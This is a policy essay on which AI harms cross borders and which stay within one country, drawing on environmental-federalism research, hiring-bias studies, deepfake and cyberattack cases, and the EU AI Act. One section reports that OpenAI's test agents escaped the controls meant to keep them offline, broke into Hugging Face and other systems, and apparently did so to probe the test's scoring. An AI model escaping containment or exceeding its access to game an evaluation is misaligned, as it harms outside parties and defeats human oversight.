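Sigman (2005), in *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies*, tested the first premise on American rivers. Under the Clean Water Act, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues pollution permits unless it authorizes a state to do so. States received this authority at different times, so Sigman could compare water quality at the same place before and after the upstream state took control. She used data from about 500 monitoring stations between 1973 and 1995 and combined five common pollutants into one index.

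Water quality was 4% lower downstream of states that ran their own programs. Sigman put the cost at about $17 million a year. Earlier studies had compared places near state borders with places further away, which might also differ in other ways, such as population. Sigman avoided most of that problem by following the same stations over time.

The effect is real but fairly small. One possible reason is that federal law limited how much a state could neglect its neighbors, even though the EPA found it difficult in practice to take a program back from a state that misbehaved. Independent countries have no equivalent of the EPA overseeing them, so they might neglect their neighbors more. The study can't show how much more, and rivers are very different from AI.

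Even a little concern for foreigners can change the formula's result. If the government in the €50 million example cares about harm to foreigners one-tenth as much as about the same harm at home, it counts €20 million for its own people and €98 million for everyone else. The total is €118 million, so it adopts the safeguard. Even a weight of about 3% would be enough. The first premise therefore has to be almost exactly true for governments to refuse safeguards that are very cheap compared with their benefits to the world. For more expensive safeguards, a much weaker version of the premise is enough. If the safeguard cost €200 million, the same government would still refuse it, although the world would gain €800 million.

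#### States big enough to act alone

A large country may also have enough at stake to act without a treaty. Suppose a safeguard would prevent €1 trillion of expected harm from AI catastrophes, and 4% of that harm would fall on the United States, roughly its share of the world's population. The American government would then have a selfish reason to require the safeguard if it cost less than €40 billion. This is a strong objection to the idea that countries won't address spillover harms without a treaty. Varian's result that the party with the most to gain makes the effort also supports this objection.

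Common rules are still needed, though. The United States would still decline safeguards costing between €40 billion and €1 trillion, and it would adopt cheaper ones only if it believed in the danger. A country can also reduce only the risks it controls. In the twenty-country example, if one of the careful countries gave up AI altogether, the yearly chance of an accident would fall from 2.0% to 1.9%.

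#### Paying other countries to be careful

Countries that would benefit from a safeguard could also pay for it. In the €50 million example, people abroad stand to gain €980 million, while the safeguard costs the government that declines it only €30 million more than its own country would gain. A payment of €31 million would leave both sides better off. Economists call this *Coasian bargaining*, after Ronald Coase. Revesz considers spillovers an "analytically unimpeachable" argument for federal intervention, but only where states cannot strike such bargains themselves.

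Oates points out that these bargains are easier when harm flows in both directions. Two countries that share a lake can both gain by agreeing to pollute less. If a river carries one country's waste into another, the upstream country gains nothing from stopping unless someone compensates it. Two countries that both develop the most capable AI models are like neighbors on a lake. Most countries develop no such models and are downstream. They can't offer to restrain their own developers in return, so they would have to offer money, access to their markets or something else the developers' governments want. With nearly two hundred countries involved, each would also be tempted to leave the compensation to the others.

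### Do governments protect people at home?

A government can easily neglect its own people, which is a problem for the second premise, that governments handle contained harms sensibly because the costs and benefits fall in the same place. Rejected job applicants are scattered and may never find out that software ranked them low, while the companies that sell the software know what a new rule would cost them and can afford lobbyists. Revesz calls this a *public choice* problem and distinguishes it from spillover, because it can happen even if no harm crosses a border and no company can move. It justifies moving the decision to a higher level only if the problem is less severe there, and companies lobby international bodies too.

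#### The race to the bottom

A more common objection is that governments competing for investment will lower their standards, even for harms that stay within their borders. This *race to the bottom* is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does what is best for itself by relaxing its rules, but all end up worse off, with laxer rules than they want. If it happens, contained harms need common rules as well.

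Revesz argues this is often a mistake. Competition among companies usually benefits their customers, and a state that competes for companies is in effect selling them the right to operate there. Anyone who thinks competition among states is destructive has to explain how it differs from competition among companies.

He supports this with an economic model by Oates and Robert Schwab. In the model, many small communities compete for investment by setting taxes and pollution limits, and no pollution crosses their borders. More investment raises local wages but also brings more pollution. Each community tightens its limits until a little more clean air is worth exactly what it costs in lost wages. Because nobody outside is affected, the limits that competition produces are also the best for society.

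The model makes the strong assumptions that workers can't move and that communities can use whatever taxes they like. Revesz accepts that relaxing such assumptions can make standards too lax, for instance when a community depends on taxing investment to pay for its services and so wants more investment than it otherwise would. But he shows that relaxing them can also make standards too strict. If a community offers low taxes to attract a prestigious factory, it may tighten its pollution rules to limit what the factory costs it. Theory alone therefore gives no general reason to prefer minimum standards to maximum ones.

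Revesz adds that a common standard might only shift the competition to other areas. If states can no longer compete by loosening pollution rules, they may loosen worker safety rules instead. In AI, countries with identical rules on hiring software could still compete through lower taxes or looser data protection.

The evidence on pollution gives the race-to-the-bottom theory little support. Oates notes that American emissions of soot and other particles had been falling since the late 1940s, well before the federal government set national air standards under a 1970 law. By 1956 there were 82 local air pollution programs. List and Gerking found no general decline in environmental quality or in spending on pollution control after the Reagan administration gave states more responsibility in the 1980s. Fredriksson and Millimet found that states spent more on pollution control when their neighbors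 did, but did not spend less when their neighbors were lax.

These findings don't settle the question for AI. Federal minimum standards applied in the 1980s, so those studies don't show what states would have done without them. Some pollutants, such as carbon monoxide, kept increasing until 1970. But a race to the bottom would probably be weaker for contained AI harms than for factory pollution, because a developer that moves abroad must still obey the rules wherever it sells.

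Spillover is also a separate problem from the race to the bottom. Revesz gives the example of a state that keeps its own air very clean while encouraging factories to build tall chimneys near the border. Its neighbors breathe the smoke even though the state isn't racing to the bottom. Similarly, a country might protect its own job applicants very well while letting its companies release models that endanger people in other countries.

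#### Countries that can't enforce their own rules

Some countries could legally ban a faulty medical chatbot but have no one to test it, so if each country is left to handle local harms, some may go unaddressed. For similar problems within a country, Oates suggests that local governments set their own standards while the central government pays for research and gives them information. An international body could similarly test medical chatbots and publish the results, and each country could decide which ones to allow. The tests would supply the missing knowledge, but they wouldn't help a country that can't enforce a ban.

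Poorer countries may prefer a single international body for another reason. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, point out that these countries struggle to take part when many organisations handle the same subject, because each has its own meetings and reports. Those organisations also have to compete for scarce machine learning experts.

### What common rules cost

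The fourth premise has good support. American environmental policy shows what can be lost when common rules leave less room for experiment. Oates, in *Environmental Federalism*, describes local governments as laboratories for new policies. States and cities experimented with emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute, and Congress used the idea in its 1990 program against acid rain. Oates doubts that Congress would have done so without that experience.

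Negotiations are also slow, and they get slower with more participants. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. An AI treaty that took eleven years would apply to very different models from the ones its negotiators had in mind. Cihon and colleagues compare one central institution with several smaller ones, not common rules with national ones, but most common rules would require such negotiations.

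They also describe a trade-off between breadth (how many countries join) and depth (how much an agreement demands). Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

For any-failure problems, broad participation in a treaty can matter a lot. Suppose a strict treaty cuts the yearly risk of an accident in each of the nineteen careful countries from 0.1% to 0.01%, but the careless country refuses to sign and stays at 10%. The total yearly risk is then about 10.2%. If a weak treaty instead leaves the careful countries at 0.1% but gets the careless one down to 2%, the total is about 3.8%, so the weak treaty is much better.

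A common rule can also fail to prevent the spillover it is meant to stop. Revesz argues that American air-quality standards failed in this way. They limited the pollution in each state's own air, which restricted purely local pollution but let states meet the limits by sending pollution elsewhere. An AI treaty would have the same flaw if it measured each country's performance by the number of AI accidents on its territory, because a country could do well while its companies' models caused accidents abroad.

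Economists disagree about how quickly the case for common rules grows as spillovers grow. *Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers*, a study of American air pollution, compares local rules that ignore neighbors with uniform rules that ignore local differences. It shows that local rules do relatively worse when each further reduction in pollution costs more than the last and those increases in cost grow. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* shows that a larger spillover can narrow the advantage of central decisions. This can happen when local governments spend more than a central one would, because residents then benefit more from their neighbors' spending. Neither result overturns the basic argument, but a low home share alone doesn't prove that a uniform rule would be best.

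### Treaties about harms at home

Even if common rules have drawbacks and a country can protect its own people, other countries may care how it treats them. Governments have made human-rights treaties on torture and discrimination for decades, although most victims live under the government responsible. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced a similar convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* listed the convention, while it was still in preparation, and the EU AI Act as examples of early lawmaking on AI.

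The convention requires members to protect people from discrimination by AI systems, but leaves them some choice about how to regulate private companies. It can therefore apply to cases like the biased hiring tool, whose harm is almost entirely local. If spillover were the only reason for international regulation, a treaty covering such harms would be unnecessary.

The reasons for a treaty on local harms are different. Some people think that everyone has a right not to suffer discrimination, and that other governments should help uphold it wherever the victims live. A treaty also makes it harder for a later government to withdraw a protection that an earlier one promised. This is especially useful when the government itself uses the AI, for example when the police use face recognition to track political opponents. It is hardest to assume that a government will weigh the harm against the benefits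 properly when it is causing the harm.

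## Harms that are hard to sort

The biased hiring tool and the AI-assisted outbreak are easy to sort because the tests of location, permission and prevention give the same result. The tests give different results for many real harms, usually because the victims' government controls some of the acts that lead to the harm and a foreign government controls the others.

### Hiring software that many employers share

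If many employers screen applicants with the same software, they may all reject a person it ranks low. Researchers call this shared reliance *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) studies it with a simple model of hiring. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or buys a ranking from a vendor that sells every firm the same one. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked candidate left. Even if the vendor's ranking is more accurate than any firm's own, the firms can make worse hires overall when they all buy it than when they rank candidates themselves, because they share its mistakes.

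*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) covers *outcome homogenisation*, the tendency of an applicant to get the same result from every company. At the extreme, every company makes the same decision about each candidate, so some get interviews at all of them and others get none. The paper's hypothesis is that homogenisation increases when hiring systems share components.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real decisions made by software from one vendor, pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Employers were unlikely to look further at applicants the software didn't recommend.

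Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The software rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if its decisions had been independent, the figure would have been roughly 0.418⁴, or 3%. (This ignores differences between jobs, but the real rate was also well above the researchers' baseline, which allows for them.) Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. One cause is that pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. The researchers also reanalyzed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, which didn't all use the same vendor. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every firm rejected was about what would be expected by chance.

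However, when pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But an applicant would need to send about 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

The study also found racial disparities that did not show up in the averages. American guidelines treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When positions were tested separately, 10.6% failed for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The figures cover only applicants who reported their race and game-based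 software from before 2023. Tools that use a language model to read CVs could do better or worse.

Under the prevention test, this is a contained harm from a common source. Britain can require employers who hire in Britain to check their software position by position, which protects British applicants whatever the United States does. The harm resembles a spillover because most of the employers were in North America, while many applicants lived elsewhere. Slightly under half of the applicants gave a country of residence, and only about 35% of those lived in the United States. If the harm was spread in the same way, an American regulator who counted only Americans would have ignored nearly two-thirds of it.

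People who look for work in several countries are an exception, because the harm to them crosses borders. Suppose an Irish engineer looks for work in Ireland, Canada and Japan, and employers in all three use the same vendor's software. An Irish law that required employers to use a variety of software would restore her chances in Ireland, but not in the other two countries. This presumably affects few people.

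People disagree about whether monoculture is bad enough to regulate. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that the analogy with farming proves little. It argues that a vendor could combine many algorithms into an "ensemble", which would perform at least as well as the separate algorithms and often better. If this is right, one country might sensibly require several vendors while another required a single well-tested product. Neither choice would hurt applicants in the other country, so there is little reason to make both countries adopt the same rule.

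### Personal data held abroad

When a company holds people's data in another country, their own government may still have a lot of power over the company. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy. OpenAI wanted Italian customers, so it added privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and restored the service about a month later.

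Italy had limited power over Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and built a search tool for the police. The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. But Clearview had no office in the EU and argued that the EU's data protection law did not apply to it. It could copy a photograph of someone in Milan from the web without selling anything in Italy, so Italy could not stop the copying by banning sales.

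OpenAI and Clearview both held data abroad, but ChatGPT's harm was contained while Clearview's was a spillover, because the data got there in different ways. A government can restrict a clinic's transfer of patient records before it happens, but it may never have had a good opportunity to act on photographs that people published years ago.

### Sexual deepfakes

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared undressed or nearly so. Some of the pictures showed children. Grok, which is made by xAI, posted many of the images publicly on X.

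Several governments acted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. California's attorney general also investigated. X responded by announcing that Grok would no longer let any user edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that it would block users from generating such pictures in countries where they are illegal.

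Blocking a feature by country lets one provider follow different rules in different places. If Malaysia forbids fake nude images, X can turn off the feature that makes them for users in Malaysia and leave it on elsewhere. This makes the harm look local, and for many victims it probably is. A schoolboy who makes a fake nude of a classmate lives in the same country as she does, and that country can forbid both the tool and the act.

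A Malaysian ban on Grok does not stop people abroad from using it to make such images. A user in Texas can still upload a photograph of a woman in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia could also block X, which would keep the image from most of her neighbors but cut everyone in the country off from a major social network. The image would still circulate in other countries, so the harm to her is partly a spillover.

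It is hard to tell how large that part is. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of AI-made intimate imagery but little systematic data on how common it is or how much damage it does. A study that recorded where the makers and victims live would help show how much a national ban can achieve.

### Election manipulation from abroad

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had commissioned the calls, and the Federal Communications Commission later fined him $6 million. The voters, the consultant and the regulator were all in the United States, so the harm was local.

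At the end of the same year, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation. According to the Treasury, the group worked with Russian military intelligence and used generative AI to write false stories about the American election for a network of imitation news sites. It had set up its own server for the AI tools because foreign hosting companies would have blocked its work, and the US had no legal power to shut that server down.

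The second case fails the location and permission tests for containment. The prevention test is harder to apply, because Americans read the stories on websites and social networks that the United States can regulate. In principle, the government could ban anonymous political posts or make platforms remove every unverified story before an election. But these rules would silence millions of Americans and damage the free election they were supposed to protect. A harm shouldn't count as preventable at home if the only rule that works does as much damage as the harm. Foreign manipulation is therefore a spillover, although labels on AI-made content and quick takedowns can reduce it.

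Experiments on persuasion don't show that a disinformation campaign changed an election result. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as persuasive as content written by people, but a false story may reach few voters, or only those who already agree with it.

Classifying election manipulation as a spillover also does not show that a treaty would help. Common rules are useful when a government neglects harm abroad because prevention costs money. But a government may want to manipulate another country's election, and it could sign an agreement against doing so and continue in secret.

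### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack can involve even more countries. In November 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the model to attack about thirty organisations around the world and had broken into a few. Anthropic had released the model in the United States, the attackers were apparently in China, and the victims were in several other places.

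Much of what is publicly known about cyberattacks that use AI comes from AI companies. Bengio and colleagues cite the companies' security analyses as evidence that criminals and groups associated with states use AI in cyber operations. The companies can see what people ask their models to do, but they see much less when an attacker runs a downloaded model on a private computer, so their reports probably undercount those attacks.

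Suppose attackers abroad use AI to break into a power company in Portugal. The attack is a spillover because Portugal has no power over the attackers or the foreign company whose model they use. It resembles a contained harm because Portugal might have stopped it by requiring the power company to install security updates and keep its control systems off the internet. How much damage attacks from abroad do therefore depends heavily on security at home. An attack by Portuguese criminals on a Portuguese company is closer to a contained harm, though Portugal still might not be able to take the AI away from them.

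Malicious software can also spread beyond its target. Western governments say the Russian military aimed the NotPetya program at Ukraine in 2017. It also crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and caused billions of dollars of damage worldwide. The attack did not involve AI, but it shows that the location of the intended victim can be a poor guide to who gets hurt.

### AI agents that reach outside systems

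A cyberattack can happen without anyone intending it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by running programs and using websites. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, during internal tests of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The main driver was a highly capable research model that OpenAI had kept for internal use.

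The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an analysis on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their report isn't an independent check on earlier events. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs from that earlier period that the models were breaking out of their test environments, which OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

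The main victim was in the same country as the developer, even though the incident sounds like a typical cross-border spillover. OpenAI is based in San Francisco and Hugging Face in New York. The United States had authority over both and could have required stronger isolation for tests like these. Judged only by the damage to the two companies, most of the harm stayed within the country.

The damage may have gone further, since Axios reports that the agents also got into other third parties' environments. OpenAI (2026), in updates to its first public notice of 21 July, said it was working with outside advisers to check the effects on these parties. Hugging Face also has users around the world who depend on the files it hosts. If any of these people or companies were outside the United States, their governments had no say in the tests.

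The main victim's location was mostly chance. The agents were looking for something useful to their task, and a French or Japanese company could have had it. A regulator should therefore estimate the home share from all the systems the agents might have reached, many of which are abroad. Tests like this put other countries at risk, even if most of the actual harm in July stayed within one country.

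Foreign governments also had fewer ways to respond to the incident than they would to a dangerous product. OpenAI had not released the main model, so other countries could not ban its sale, and laws that apply only once a company places a model on the market may do little to regulate internal testing. A country could bar OpenAI from selling there unless the company tested its models more safely. That might work for a market as large as the EU, but small countries have less leverage.

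An incident in Australia is closer to the usual idea of a spillover. In June 2026, an AI agent reached an online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the public learned of it only in September. Australian patients and the agency that runs the portal faced the greatest risk. Australia controls the portal's security, so it could have made access harder. The incident would be a spillover if the agent ran in another country, because Australia would have had no authority over the test or task it was carrying out. It would be contained if a company ran the agent in Australia, where the government could have set conditions on its use.

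Australia would also have needed to know about the intrusion before it could close the gap in the portal or warn patients, and the developer may be the only one with a full record of what its agent did. A duty to report such incidents quickly to the affected country would help, but the country where the developer operates would have to impose it.

### Help with biological weapons

An outbreak started with a model's help would cross borders, but this doesn't show how likely a model is to help anyone start one. The best direct evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from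 a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

The study randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants the laboratory methods. The people who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

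The main outcome was success in all three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) achieved. The difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for instance, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this gap was also not quite statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

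This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The AI group also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish.

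The trial also left out some real obstacles. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and were given their materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They did the steps as separate tasks and never had to combine them into one project. Succeeding in the trial is therefore much easier than carrying out a real attack.

#### Later evidence on novices

Tests on a computer give a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. The models often did even better alone, which suggests the novices weren't getting the most out of them. But these problems required no laboratory work, which is where most participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues got stuck.

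A later reanalysis suggests that poor manual skill was only part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, focusing on one task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and then assemble them. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 (21%) finished the task. The notebooks showed that many had requested the right pieces along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and a suitable method, so up to 41% (12 of 29) succeeded at the practical step.

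Rodriguez and colleagues also found that mid-2025 models often gave bad advice and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. This is a good reason not to apply the 5.2% figure to current models. But better advice alone doesn't establish a new figure, because a novice with perfect advice may still contaminate the cells, and nobody has yet published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

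There is even less evidence that AI would do this without a human attacker. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, obtained materials, or released a pathogen. It still regards the danger as serious, because agents with broad goals and weak supervision could take steps nobody asked for.

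#### Likelihood and reach

None of this evidence changes how far an outbreak would spread. To use invented numbers, suppose that without AI there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a novice starts an outbreak that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is 100 a year. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely, it would add 42 expected deaths a year. At 2.62 times, it would add 162, and if it made no difference, it would add none. In every case, a country with 1% of the world's people would suffer about 1% of the added deaths.

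The multipliers come from laboratory tasks and don't really apply to attacks, but the example shows why the two questions need separate answers. Someone who expects 2026 models to be far more helpful has more reason to spend money on common rules, but that expectation doesn't change where the victims would live.

A contagious virus can spread from one country to all of them, but a toxin mainly hurts people near where someone releases it. If an attacker in Canada used a model from the United States to make a toxin and poison Canadians, the harm from the model's release would still be largely a spillover, even though all the victims would be in one country. Canada could police the attacker and the sale of materials, but it already bans poisoning people, and it had no control over the model's release.

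### How a contained harm starts to spill

The trial by Hong and colleagues used models including o3 and Gemini 2.5, ordinary commercial products that a company could also have used to sort CVs. Classifying models as "local" or "cross-border" would quickly go wrong because the most capable ones can cause both kinds of harm.

A government's ability to keep a model out of its country also depends on how people get access to it. If a company has to import a product, the government can stop it at the border or in the shops. If the company offers the product online from abroad, a ban depends on the company's cooperation or on blocking its website, and determined users can get around a block. If the company publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, anyone can download a copy and run it privately. After that, neither the company nor its government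 can reliably withdraw the model. They can't reliably withdraw stolen weights either, though the thieves may not share them.

Deepfakes show how much difference this can make. Suppose that people in Malaysia make 80% of the fake nudes of Malaysian women, all with a single online service, and that a national block stops 90% of those. The block then prevents 72% of the harm. If half of those people switch to a downloaded model, which the block doesn't affect, it prevents only 36%. These numbers are invented too, but they show how a harm can become harder to prevent at home even though the victims and most of the culprits haven't moved. Malaysia could still punish people for making or sharing the images if it could find them.

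Copying an AI matters less when the person using it is also the one it hurts. If someone downloads a bad medical chatbot and follows its advice, the harm stays in their country, and their government can at least warn people and stop clinics from using it. When the user hurts someone else, a copy anywhere with an internet connection may be enough to cause the harm. A rule that depends on controlling the local market works best when the people at risk are local customers, or when local businesses use the AI on the people at risk.

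The table gives the result for each harm. A harm has more than one row if the result depends on how the harm came about.

| Harm | Where the victims are | What their own government can do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in shared hiring software | Many countries, each of which allows the software | Regulate employers who hire there | Contained, from a common source |
| Misuse of data that people or companies send abroad | The country the data came from | Ban the transfer or set conditions | Mostly contained |
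| Misuse of data copied from the web by a foreign company | Anywhere | Impose fines that may be hard to collect | Spillover |
| Deepfakes by local users of an online service | Mostly the users' own country | Restrict the service and punish users | Mostly contained |
| Deepfakes by users abroad | Anywhere | Limit viewing at home | Spillover |
| Deepfakes by local users of a downloaded model | Mostly the users' own country | Punish users, but not withdraw the model | Contained in principle, hard to prevent |
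| Election manipulation from abroad | The country holding the election | Label or remove some content | Spillover |
| Cyberattacks from abroad | The target country, sometimes many others | Require better security | Spillover |
| The Hugging Face intrusion | Mainly the United States | Require safer testing | Harm mostly contained, risk spills over |
| The Medicare portal incident | Australia | Secure the portal | Spillover if the agent ran abroad |
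| An AI-assisted outbreak | Potentially every country | Prepare a medical response | Spillover, of uncertain likelihood |

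## The EU's high-risk rules and whom they protect

The EU AI Act classifies the hiring tool as high-risk, so its provider will have to check it for bias before selling it in the Union. These rules control what companies sell and use in the Union, so they mostly protect people there. A European company may still sell a system abroad that it could not legally sell at home.

### How a system becomes high-risk

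Under Article 6 of the Act, a system can become high-risk in two ways. One is through product-safety law. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a *safety component* of one of these products, or is itself such a product, and if the product law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. (Some product laws let manufacturers do the check themselves if they follow official technical standards. They keep that option when they add AI.)

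*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, narrowed this category. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. In a lift, software that stops the doors from closing on someone would count, but software that chooses which floor to wait at would not, as long as its errors only make people wait longer.

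The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under the 11 laws left in Section A. For products in Section B, which also include cars, trains and aircraft, the EU instead puts similar requirements into each product type's own rules. The new requirements for machinery must apply by 2 August 2028.

The other way to become high-risk is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas:

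- biometrics, such as recognising faces at a distance;
- critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply;
- education, such as grading exams;
- employment, such as sorting job applications;
- essential services, such as credit scoring and decisions on welfare benefits;
- law enforcement, such as assessing how reliable evidence is;
- migration, asylum and border control, such as examining visa applications;
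- justice and democracy, such as tools meant to influence how people vote.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its *intended purpose*, the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because someone could ask it to rank CVs. But an employer who sets up a chatbot to rank CVs has given it a high-risk purpose, and Article 25 then treats the employer as the provider, with all the duties a software company would have.

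Article 6 also exempts a listed use if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or prepare for an assessment. Software that converts CVs into a standard format could qualify. A listed system that *profiles* people, meaning that it automatically evaluates them from their personal data, is always high-risk, so software that scores applicants could not qualify.

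The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must write down its assessment, show it to a national authority on request and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept this registration but removed two of the required entries, including the short summary of the provider's reasons, so outsiders have less information for checking a provider's claim.

Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the annex's eight areas, and only if the new use is at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission must review the list every year, according to the European Commission (2025). It has to consider 11 factors, including how many people the system could harm, whether they can opt out, how much less power they have than the deployer, and whether anyone can reverse the result. None of the factors concerns where the victims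 live, so a use that could harm people in many countries has no stronger claim to be listed than one that could harm the same number in one country.

### What the hiring tool's provider has to do

Suppose a Dutch company wants to start selling the hiring tool in 2028. It first needs a *risk management system*, which means identifying the harms the tool could foreseeably do, reducing them and testing the result. The company has to consider both intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as an employer choosing nurses with a tool designed for warehouse jobs. It has to repeat the process for as long as it sells the tool.

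The data must be relevant and representative enough for the tool's purpose, and the company must check for biases that could lead to discrimination. The data must also suit the place where employers will use the tool. Records of American applicants may be a poor guide to Dutch applicants, who have different schools, qualifications and career paths.

Checking for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity, which European data protection law restricts. The Omnibus lets providers of high-risk systems use such data if they strictly need it to find and correct bias and no other data would work. They must keep it secure, share it with nobody and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Employers who use the tool may use such data under the same conditions, but the Omnibus does not require them to.

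The company then writes technical documentation, makes the tool keep logs, and gives employers instructions that describe its accuracy and limits. It must also make *human oversight* possible. A recruiter should be able to understand what the tool can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, and overrule it.

If the tool uses another company's general-purpose model, the Dutch company will need information that only the model's developer has. The two companies must agree in writing on what information and technical access the developer will supply. Since the Omnibus, breaching this duty can lead to a fine.

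The Dutch company then carries out a *conformity assessment* of its hiring tool. It does this itself, because biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that may need a check by an outside body. It signs a declaration that the tool meets the requirements, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in the EU database.

An employer who buys the tool must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. After the sale, the provider must keep collecting information on how the tool performs. It must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, to the authority of the member state where they happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so illegal discrimination by the tool could count.

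A provider could meet these duties and still miss bias like that in pymetrics' hiring software, which did not show up in averages across all positions. The Act requires providers to look for bias but does not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable or whether they must test each position separately. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical details but are behind schedule.

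### Who enforces the duties

National *market surveillance authorities* do most of the enforcement. They can demand documents from the provider, order it to fix the tool, and take the tool off the market. If the Dutch authority finds a fault that also affects other countries, it must tell the Commission and the other member states, which can object to its decision or follow it. National equality bodies can also obtain the documents through the authority. This is useful because they may know far more about discrimination than an office that mainly inspects products.

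According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a rejected applicant can complain to the authority and ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover for most breaches of the high-risk duties, and €35 million or 7% for a banned practice, whichever is higher in each case.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive power over two kinds of AI system. The first kind contains a general-purpose model developed by the system's provider or another company in the same corporate group. The second forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities keep power over several sensitive cases of the first kind, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts.

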